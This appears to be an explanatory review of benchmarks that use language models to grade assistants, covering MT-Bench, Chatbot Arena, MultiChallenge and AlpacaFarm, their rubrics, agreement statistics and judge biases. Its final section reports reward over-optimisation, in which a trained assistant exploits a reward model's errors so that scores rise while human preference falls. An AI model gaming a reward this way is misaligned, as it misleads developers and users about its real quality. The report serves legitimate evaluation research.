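# Benchmarks That Use Language Models to Grade AI Assistants: MT-Bench, AlpacaFarm, PandaLM and Their Successors, and How Their Rubrics Compare

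## What does it mean to have a language model grade an assistant?

An AI assistant is a language model trained to carry out requests in ordinary language. A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests and a way to score the answers. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code. But a program can't check the answers to most requests, such as those for help with an email or ideas for the weekend. Since 2023, many benchmarks have used a second language model, called the judge, to grade such answers. The judge receives the request, one or more answers, and written instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict. The benchmark then combines the verdicts on all its requests into a leaderboard score. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model.

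### Why the older tests fall short

Before that, the usual test was the multiple-choice exam, which is easy to grade and requires no judgment from the grader. Its weakness is that picking an answer is a different task from producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It used clues in the options to reach 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten.

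Multiple-choice tests can also miss differences that users notice. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind several of the systems described here, lists results for LLaMA-13B, a raw language model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations that users had shared. LLaMA scored 47.0 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and Vicuna scored 52.1. In blind votes by the public, Vicuna's rating was 235 points higher, which corresponds to winning about four in five votes against LLaMA.

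Two earlier automatic measures, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, score free text by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when all good outputs look alike. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues give the example of a request for a weekend activity where the reference answer is about sports. A suggestion to have dinner with friends would score very low, though nothing is wrong with it.

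The remaining option is to use human graders, who are slow and cost money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports about 3,000 votes from 58 graders, most of them graduate students, who were paid $20 per 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.76, plus platform charges, for two crowdworkers' ratings of a single answer, and had to screen the workers first. At a dollar a judgement, having three graders compare one new model with five others on 80 questions would cost $1,200, and the next version of the model would need the same grading again.

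### The Vicuna test

The immediate forerunner of today's benchmarks was a rough attempt to avoid that cost. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post that announced the chatbot on 30 March, described a test of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the questions and graded the answers. It read two chatbots' answers in a single prompt and gave each a score out of ten, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. The post's title credited Vicuna with 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

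The post's table is a better warning than the asterisk. Vicuna's total was 638 when GPT-4 read its answers beside ChatGPT's, and 704 beside those of Alpaca, a weaker model, so its score depended in part on the opponent. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at grading code and mathematics. It later retired the test. A notice in the project's archive, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, points readers to newer questions because the old ones are "relatively easy".

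### Three forms of judging

The Vicuna test mixed comparing answers with scoring them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* separates the two and adds a third form, grading with a reference answer. A request borrowed from Zhang and colleagues can illustrate all three. A user asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. Answer A suggests, in two sentences, washing them with a mild detergent and letting them air-dry, or using a deodoriser. Answer B lists seven steps, with an introduction and a closing line. It also covers washing and drying, and adds baking soda, a night in the freezer and alternating with a second pair of shoes.

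In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the request and both answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation as factors to consider. A judge that follows this prompt will probably pick B. Careful designers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because many judges are biased towards whichever comes first.

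In single-answer grading, which other papers call pointwise scoring or direct assessment, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. The handbook's prompt for this form asks for a score from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If A and B both get an 8, the scores don't show a difference that was plain side by side. The prompt also replaces "depth of explanation" with "clarity", which alone favours A a little.

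In reference-guided grading, which can be combined with either of the other forms, the judge also receives a reference answer. If the reference says to wash the shoes, dry them fully and leave baking soda in them overnight, A covers two of those points and B covers all three. An answer with different but equally sound advice would score badly, which is a milder form of the weekend problem. References help most when only one answer is right. Chandak and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 grade answers to problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions, with and without the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.98 with the answer and 0.72 without. Multiple choice scored 0.26 on the same scale.

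The choice between pairwise and single-answer grading is mostly a trade-off between cost and stability. Ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. Many benchmarks therefore compare each model only with a fixed baseline model. Single-answer grading needs one verdict per answer, however many models are tested. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that it may miss fine differences, and that its scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced.

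### What a rubric is

A judge's rubric is the set of written criteria it must apply, along with any scale or points attached to them. "Consider helpfulness, accuracy and clarity" is a minimal rubric. In a more detailed rubric by Zhang and colleagues, human and machine graders answered a separate multiple-choice question for each of five criteria (helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness), and each option was worth between 1 and 5 points.

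More recent benchmarks often use a new rubric for every request. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the judge answers yes or no to each statement in a list, and some statements lower the score if they are true. For the gym shoes, the list might include "tells the user to let the shoes dry completely" and a negative statement, "recommends direct heat". The order of answers then can't sway the judge, and it doesn't have to interpret a ten-point scale.

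A judge can use a rubric to compare answers in pairs or to score them one at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, cites a study of US exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as a judge that scored answers singly with the same kind of rubric.

### The numbers that benchmarks report

A model's win rate is the share of requests on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline model's. The rate also depends on how the benchmark counts ties. With 44 wins, 28 losses and 8 ties on 80 requests, the win rate is 55% if a tie counts as a loss, 60% if it counts as half a win, and 61% if the benchmark drops ties.

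The MT-Bench paper measures agreement as the chance that two different graders, picked at random, give the same verdict on a question picked at random. By this measure, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without being a better grader than they are. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so their agreement is 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. Agreement also depends on whether ties are counted. In the first round of MT-Bench questions, pairwise GPT-4's agreement with human graders was 66% with ties and 85% without.

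Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders chose each option at their usual rates but independently of each other. For example, in 100 comparisons without ties, a judge and a person might each choose the longer answer 80 times. If they both choose the longer answer in 70 cases and the shorter one in 10, p_o is 0.80. p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each had chosen the longer answer only half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. The MATH figures above use a similar statistic, Scott's π, which pools the two graders' rates to estimate p_e.

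Spearman correlation compares two rankings of models instead of single verdicts. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The result depends heavily on which models are in the list, because strong models are easier to tell from weak ones than from each other. The June 2023 LMSYS leaderboard lists 20 models with both an MT-Bench score from a GPT-4 judge and a rating from human votes, and the correlation between the two orders is 0.97. For the top four models alone it is 0.4, because the judge ranked GPT-3.5 second and the voters ranked it fourth.

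Average scores can also correlate highly even when individual verdicts are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of two pools of human workers, using Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.56 for individual answers, and rose to 0.85 and 0.90 when the ratings were averaged over each dataset.

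### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley-Terry model

The human ranking in many of these comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS started in April 2023 and that a company now runs under the name Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any request and receives side-by-side answers from two unnamed models. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting, and can pick either model as the winner, call a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues gave voters no rubric and asked only for comparisons, because they thought it too difficult to hold a large crowd to one consistent standard. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, has since put the total above 82 million.

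To turn votes into a ranking, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model. This gives every model m a strength ξ_m and assumes that

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about 73%. The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so it can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. Two models can be compared without any direct votes between them, provided that a chain of common opponents links them. The site first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

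A sample table in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, shows how fine the distinctions are. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, and an earlier preview of the same model follows with 1,098. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, that gap means winning about 54% of votes. Detecting differences this small takes many votes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 before a model appears on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method also assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons.

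Human voters have biases too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one mode of the site favoured the answer on the left, and the fit has corrected for this since May 2026. Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better, which is a good argument for asking people to compare answers.

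### Intent, preference and rubric

These scores don't necessarily measure how well an assistant served its user, because only the user knows what they meant. In the gym shoes example, the user may have a match in an hour, in which case the deodoriser in answer A is the only useful advice. A rater who doesn't know about the match may still prefer B for its detail, while another prefers A because it is short, and Zhang and colleagues treat both preferences as reasonable. Scoring with a rubric makes the result depend on the chosen criteria, so B wins if the criterion is completeness, but A wins if it is conciseness.

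Chatbot Arena comes closest to measuring whether an answer does what the user intended, because the voter also wrote the request. But a voter can still prefer a wrong answer if they cannot spot the mistake. Graders in the MT-Bench study judged answers to questions that researchers had written. No user needed those answers, so the votes record only preference. A judge model is further removed from users' intent, since its agreement with people shows that it can predict what raters like, but not whether raters like what users need.

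Rubrics can sometimes reflect what a user needs better than preferences do, because the people who write them may know things that a casual reader does not. *SoK* finds that pairwise comparison is good at ranking answers by quality, while rubrics capture which issues an answer addresses. Covering the right issues may matter more to someone with a legal problem, because a well-written answer that omits the deadline for filing a claim is worse than a clumsy one that mentions it.

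## What does MT-Bench test, and how well does its judge match people?

MT-Bench, which LMSYS built to replace the Vicuna test, also has 80 questions. MT stands for multi-turn, because in each question the assistant answers a request and then a follow-up that builds on it. After running Chatbot Arena for two months, LMSYS sorted visitors' prompts into eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a given text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The researchers then wrote ten questions for each category by hand, based on their own idea of a demanding request.

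One writing question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A mathematics question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for the x that makes f(x) zero. Since f(2) is 0 and there is no other real solution, an assistant that gets the first turn right can answer the second without solving the cubic equation.

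Models that score similarly on the opening requests can differ on the follow-ups. In LMSYS's results, WizardLM-13B and WizardLM-30B, two sizes of an open model, scored 7.12 and 7.13 on first turns but 5.59 and 6.89 on second turns. GPT-4's score rose from 8.96 to 9.03.

For the leaderboard, GPT-4 grades each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades. Each grade is a single number for overall quality, including both accuracy and creativity. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that the benchmark largely neglects safety.

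A training experiment in the same paper helps show what raises an MT-Bench score. Meta's base model LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 on MT-Bench and 35.2 on the MMLU exam. After training on about 3,000 selected conversations, it scored 5.95 and 37.3. Training on the full set of 257,000 conversation segments gave 6.00 and 47.1. The researchers concluded that training on a small, good dataset quickly gives a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Users like that style too, so the gain is worth having, but the two trained models were nearly ten points apart on MMLU despite having almost the same MT-Bench score.

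### Why the judge sees the whole conversation

The researchers first tried giving the judge a separate prompt for each turn, but the judge confused the two assistants' answers. In one test, the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A wrote a plan for its second example, Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. GPT-4, the judge, misidentified the second example as the *Mona Lisa*, which was on assistant B's list, and chose B as the winner.

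The final prompt therefore contains each assistant's full conversation, one after the other, and an instruction for the judge to focus on the second question. The researchers found that this greatly reduced such mix-ups but did not publish a count.

### Reference answers in mathematics

GPT-4 could also be misled by a wrong answer in its prompt when grading mathematics, even on a question it could solve by itself. One question asks for the total cost of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, which is $280. Assistant A answered $115 and assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared assistant B right. When given only the question, it answered $280.

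To measure this, the researchers took ten mathematics questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B and had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, for 20 judgements in total. They counted a failure when GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the default prompt, it failed 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem step by step before grading cut that to 6, but it still sometimes copied an assistant's mistake into its own working. In the third method, GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the assistants' answers, then judged them with its solution in the prompt as a reference, and failed 3 times.

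Ten questions is a very small sample, but a fall from 14 to 3 is large, and the later result on MATH by Chandak and colleagues is consistent with it. The method depends on the references being right. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the AI company Inflection found wrong reference solutions for nearly 25% of the examples in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Those three categories make up three-eighths of MT-Bench, so the errors affected about 9% of the benchmark. They lowered the best models' scores most, because a judge using a wrong reference marks down correct answers. Inflection published a corrected version.

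### The comparison with human graders

The evidence for trusting the judge comes from comparing its verdicts with people's. Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair of models in both orders, and if its preference reversed, the result counted as a tie. The 58 human graders each judged at least 20 questions. They saw two anonymous conversations and voted on each turn separately. They could skip up to five questions, and they could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those in mathematics.

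The table gives the agreement rates, with the number of vote pairs behind each in brackets.

| Graders compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| First turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| First turn: two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Second turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| Second turn: two people | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

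The paper's headline figure of "over 80% agreement" comes from the right-hand column, which counts only comparisons where the person picked a winner and GPT-4 picked one and kept its choice when the answers were swapped. In those comparisons, they chose the same winner 85% of the time. The column leaves out 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons (36%), and the percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of those. Guessing also produces more agreement when ties are excluded. Correcting for guessing gives a first-turn kappa of 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

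The lower figure, which counts ties, somewhat understates how well the judge matches people, because the instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly and GPT-4's prompt did not. But the higher figure can make a bad judge look better than it is. The researchers also tested three judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. With ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges were more prone to position bias, so more of their verdicts flipped and became ties, and dropping the ties hid this.

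Others who cite the result tend to leave out the tie rule. For example, the MT-Bench card in *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting benchmarks, gives an 80% agreement rate as its evidence of validity and doesn't mention ties.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by siding with the majority. The researchers therefore measured how often a person agrees with the majority of the human graders, and they treat this rate as the upper limit for any judge. On first turns, the limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's agreement was close to the limit without ties, at 85%, but well below it with ties, at 66%. The limit is slightly too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

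When graders disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed them its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that the judge may help people judge better. That is possible, but the figures would be the same if GPT-4 had argued persuasively for wrong verdicts, and it did write a clear explanation of why the books cost $295, which was the wrong total.

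Agreement also depended on which models GPT-4 was comparing. It was around 70% for pairs with similar win rates, where guessing would get 50%, and nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. The 85% is an average over models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Developers usually want to know whether a new model beats its closest rival, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

### Crowding near the top

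In June 2023 GPT-4 led the leaderboard with 8.99, followed by GPT-3.5 with 7.94, Claude-v1 with 7.90 and Claude-instant-v1 with 7.85. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 was about six points out of a possible 1,600. The Arena's ratings put those two models in the opposite order and implied that visitors would prefer Claude-v1 to GPT-3.5 in about 57% of decisive votes.

GPT-4 was scoring near the top of MT-Bench's scale less than a month after the benchmark's release. When an answer to an ordinary request already earns a 9 or a 10, a better answer can score little or no higher, and whole-number grades hide small improvements. Only a handful of hard questions still separate strong models, and some of those had faulty reference answers. Single-answer grading also makes models harder to tell apart, since it produced more ties than pairwise comparison when the researchers converted its scores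 into verdicts.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, January 2025) describes MT-Bench as saturated, with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all scoring near the maximum. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which introduces a newer conversation benchmark, reports that frontier models score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

### Who still reports it

MT-Bench remains in use, mostly for smaller models and for research on methods. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that builds open models, gives scores in English and Japanese. The English questions hardly separate the project's 8-billion-parameter model (7.79), its 32-billion-parameter model (7.86) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (7.85). The Japanese version separates them better, with scores of 7.54, 7.82 and 7.33 respectively.

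All three English scores are below the 7.94 that GPT-3.5 received in 2023. These models reason before answering and are probably not worse than GPT-3.5, so stricter grading is the likelier explanation. MT-Bench scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge and prompt. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on preferences, used an adapted prompt that returns a number without an explanation.

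Other researchers now use the questions to study judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer every question ten times. Each model then graded all the answers, including its own, for 4,000 scores per model. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), the judge scores one criterion at a time, and its prompt forbids a 10 for any answer with even a minor flaw. The limit on 10s seems to be a response to the crowding of scores near the top, although it can't make the questions harder.

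### Longer conversations

MT-Bench's conversations have only two turns, and most of its successors add more. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, describes MT-Bench++, which extends the original questions to eight turns, and MT-Eval, which compares how models do on single requests and in conversation. It also covers Multi-IF, which gives models instructions about style and format in eight languages, where a program can check whether the model followed them.

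*MT-Bench-101* (2024) is the most systematic of the early ones. It has 1,388 dialogues, averaging about three turns each (4,208 in total), divided into 13 tasks, one of which tests memory for earlier parts of the conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026) says the tasks fall under three broad abilities: perceptivity, adaptability and interactivity. Separate task scores can show where a model is weak, which a single MT-Bench average can't. *MT-Bench-101* tested 21 models and found that neither common alignment techniques nor chat-specific designs had clearly improved multi-turn ability. This is surprising because training on conversations more than doubled LLaMA's MT-Bench score. It suggests that much of that gain was in how the model answers, and less in how it follows a conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* criticizes MT-Bench-101 for having no planned range of difficulty and for scoring that can vary from run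 to run.

*SEQUOR* has much longer conversations of 50 turns, in which the user's constraints keep changing. Like MT-Bench, it uses a judge without reference answers.

### MultiChallenge

Length by itself may not be what makes conversation hard. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, built MultiChallenge from 273 conversations that average only five turns, and found no visible link between the number of turns and the models' results. They aimed at four specific failures instead:

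- Instruction retention: a user planning a children's film festival says at the start never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Several requests later, the suggestions must still comply.
- Inference memory: a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. Nothing in the last request mentions nuts.
- Reliable versioned editing: after several changes to a schedule, the user wants to return to the plan as it stood before one particular change.
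- Self-coherence: the assistant has explained that an e-reader needs registering once it is on Wi-Fi. The user then says that it is connected and only choosing a book remains, and most models agreed.

The conversation is already written, and the model under test supplies only the final answer. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave the judge the whole conversation and general criteria for passing. Its verdicts matched human raters' only 37% of the time. People failed about 77% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about twice as often. This judge must therefore have passed at least half of the answers that people failed. Much like GPT-4 when grading mathematics, it couldn't reliably spot mistakes that it would probably have made itself.

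To fix this, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave each test question a rubric consisting of a single yes-or-no question written by a person. In the dessert example, the judge is given the final answer and checks whether any recipe contains nuts. It doesn't need the earlier conversation, because the person who wrote the rubric has already worked out what matters. Agreement with human raters rose to 94%. But the test is narrow, since a bad dessert recipe passes if it has no nuts. The researchers also had to leave out conversations whose rubric question was too hard for the judge.

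The best score at launch was only 41.4%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the way questions were selected contributed a lot to this low score. The benchmark kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed, so the average score of those six could hardly have exceeded 50%. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the test against the six. The bias matters less for models released since.

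Scores have climbed quickly. In *MultiChallenge Update* (2026), Gupta and Siegel changed the judge from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 conversations, a fifth of the total, to remove ambiguities. These changes improved the judge's agreement with people by more than five percentage points, but scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro then led with 65.67, two other models were within 2.5 points, and Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66 might be a soft ceiling. Editing earlier versions was the hardest task, with a best score of 57.50.

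Scores on MultiChallenge have since risen. Scale Labs now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70 and Muse Spark at 75.52. Their margins of error are between four and just over five points, so the three ranges overlap, and MultiChallenge is becoming less able to separate the best models too. It is still more useful to developers of smaller models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), one company's account of building its own assistant, uses MultiChallenge in English and Russian, alongside the second version of Arena-Hard.

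## How does AlpacaFarm simulate human feedback?

AlpacaFarm, which a group based mostly at Stanford University released in May 2023, uses language models as judges both during and after training, whereas MT-Bench uses them only after. Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. A researcher comparing training methods has to pay people to make those comparisons and then to grade each resulting model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) puts the cost of one such experiment at $3,150 and the wait at several days. Replacing the people with language models cut this to $70 and a few hours.

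AlpacaFarm's simulator is meant for comparing training methods, not for building a good assistant from simulated preferences. A researcher tries many methods in the simulator, then runs the winner once on real human data. Dubois and colleagues therefore count the simulator as a success if it ranks the methods in the same order as human feedback would.

### How a model learns from comparisons

All the methods start from the same model, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 requests with example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model writes two answers to each of another 10,000 requests, and a person or a judge picks the better one. The simplest methods learn directly from these picks. Binary FeedME, for example, just trains the model further on the winning answers.

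The more successful methods first train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with answers in place of chatbots, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The researchers can then score as many new answers as they like without collecting more preferences. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration trains the assistant on the answers that best-of-n selects, so that it needs to write only one. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the assistant step by step to increase the average of

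R(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p_SFT(y|x) )

Here R is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and p and p_SFT are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to that answer. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength.

### Thirteen judges and a coin

The simulator has 13 judges. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in the number of worked examples, the output format and how many comparisons they contain. Two of the GPT-4 prompts contain opposite instructions, one to prefer long answers and the other to prefer short ones.

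The software shuffles the order of the two answers to offset the judges' position bias. It also samples each verdict with some randomness, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. The simulated judges and the human raters both had to pick a winner. ChatGPT sometimes did not, so Dubois and colleagues made words such as "Neither" less likely in its output. The human raters could mark an answer as only slightly better, which they did in about 18% of cases, but this counted as an ordinary win.

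For training, the simulator also reverses 25% of the verdicts at random. It does this by picking the winner at random in half of the comparisons instead of using a judge. Half of these random picks would match the judge's verdict, so a quarter of all verdicts end up reversed. Using the judges half as often also cuts the cost per 1,000 comparisons from $12 to $6, compared with $300 for human raters.

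For evaluation, the simulator uses the same 13 judges without the reversals. Random reversals wouldn't change the order of the models, only make it harder to see. A true win rate of w would become

0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5w

so models at 60% and 50% would come out at 55% and 50%, with half the gap between them.

### Copying people or agreeing with them

AlpacaFarm deliberately reverses a quarter of its simulated judges' verdicts, which makes sense only if the aim is to imitate human raters, including their errors. Without the reversals, the 13 judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. With no ties, guessing would give 50%. One of the 13, a GPT-4 prompt, reached 68%, so a researcher who wanted only agreement could have used it alone.

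A single prompt is much more consistent than a group of people, though. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the rate at which one verdict differs from the majority of three drawn from the same source:

| Source of verdicts | Variability |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.35 |
| 13 judges, for evaluation | 0.26 |
| 13 judges with 25% reversals, for training | 0.43 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |

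The training version of the simulator is noisier than real raters and the evaluation version is less noisy, with the human figure about halfway between them. Most of the variation among the judges came from the underlying model. Judges that ran on GPT-4 tended to agree with one another, however their prompts were worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for newer judges, with one judge repeating its own verdict 86% of the time but different judges agreeing only 76% of the time.

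The simulated judges differ from people in taste as well as in variability. A majority vote should remove much of the random variation, yet the majority of four simulated verdicts still differed from the majority of four human verdicts in 38% of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human majority, which would shift with a different four people. The rest comes from the difference in taste, which averaging will not remove.

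### The 805 test requests

The finished models answer 805 requests, and the judges compare each answer with one from the baseline model, Davinci003. The requests come from five existing test sets:

- 252 from Self-Instruct, a project on generating training requests with a language model
- 188 from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a chatbot
- 156 from the test set for Koala, an academic chatbot
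- 129 from Anthropic's test of helpfulness
- 80 from the Vicuna test

Typical requests are for the causes of the Great Depression, toys for imaginative play, or help writing more neatly. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, later used the same 805 requests.

To check that this mixture resembled real use, Dubois and colleagues compared it with 200 requests that visitors had typed into the public demo of Alpaca, Stanford's chatbot. They excluded anything personal, toxic or unsafe, and questions about the chatbot itself. They needed a substitute for these requests because the demo's terms of use prevented them from publishing them. They scored the same systems on both sets, and the win rates matched closely (R² = 0.97), with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the rankings. The simulated judges graded both sets, so the check supports the choice of requests but doesn't test whether the judges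 were right.

### Did the rankings carry over?

For the main test, Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice, first using language-model judges both to supply the training preferences and to grade the results, and then using people for both tasks. The models marked with an asterisk were already trained, and the two SFT models never learned from preferences, so only the grading differs for these models.

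| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001* | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B* | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings of the ten systems in the table have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and differ only in two swaps between neighbours. Some of the four ready-made models are easy to place, since GPT-4 is far ahead of everything else and untrained LLaMA is far behind. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94, with a single swap among the remaining six systems. The four methods that learned from preferences are in the same order in both rankings. That is good evidence for the simulator, but four is a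 small number of methods, and the simulated gap between PPO and best-of-1024 is about the size of the margin of error on each.

In one of the swaps, human raters preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples, while the judges preferred the one trained on 52,000. In the other, people ranked PPO above ChatGPT, by 55.1% to 52.9%, while the judges put ChatGPT well ahead. It would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model were better than ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues suspect the cause is length, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Its answers averaged 333 characters, and those of PPO after 40 steps of training on human preferences averaged 683.

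The simulator predicted some gains better than others. PPO improved on the starting model by 10.1 points in simulation and by 10.8 points with human feedback. Binary FeedME showed no change in simulation, but people rated the trained model 6.4 points below the starting model. The simulator also rated every trained model below the baseline, whereas people clearly preferred PPO to the baseline.

The judges shared some of people's preferences in style. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the judges 64%. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Training on either kind of preference therefore made answers longer, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, when asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited the German people. After PPO on human preferences, it gave a short history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. After PPO on simulated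 preferences, it described a Roman conquest and a renaming to "Berlinium", neither of which happened. Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether training improved the models' accuracy.

### When more training does harm

A reward model only estimates what raters like. Training against it improves the assistant's answers at first, but if training goes on long enough, the assistant starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Its scores keep rising while people like its answers less. Developers need to know when this over-optimisation begins.

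With human preferences, the win rates of the trained models rose and then fell as training or sampling continued. PPO usually peaked after 40 to 80 steps out of 390. Best-of-n did best at around 16 answers per request, so going to 1,024 meant generating 64 times as many answers for no benefit. The simulator with 13 judges and random reversals reproduced this rise and fall. With a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell. That prompt agreed with people about as often as the whole pool did, but a researcher using it would have concluded that more training was always better and that best-of-1024 easily beat PPO, both the opposite of what human feedback showed.

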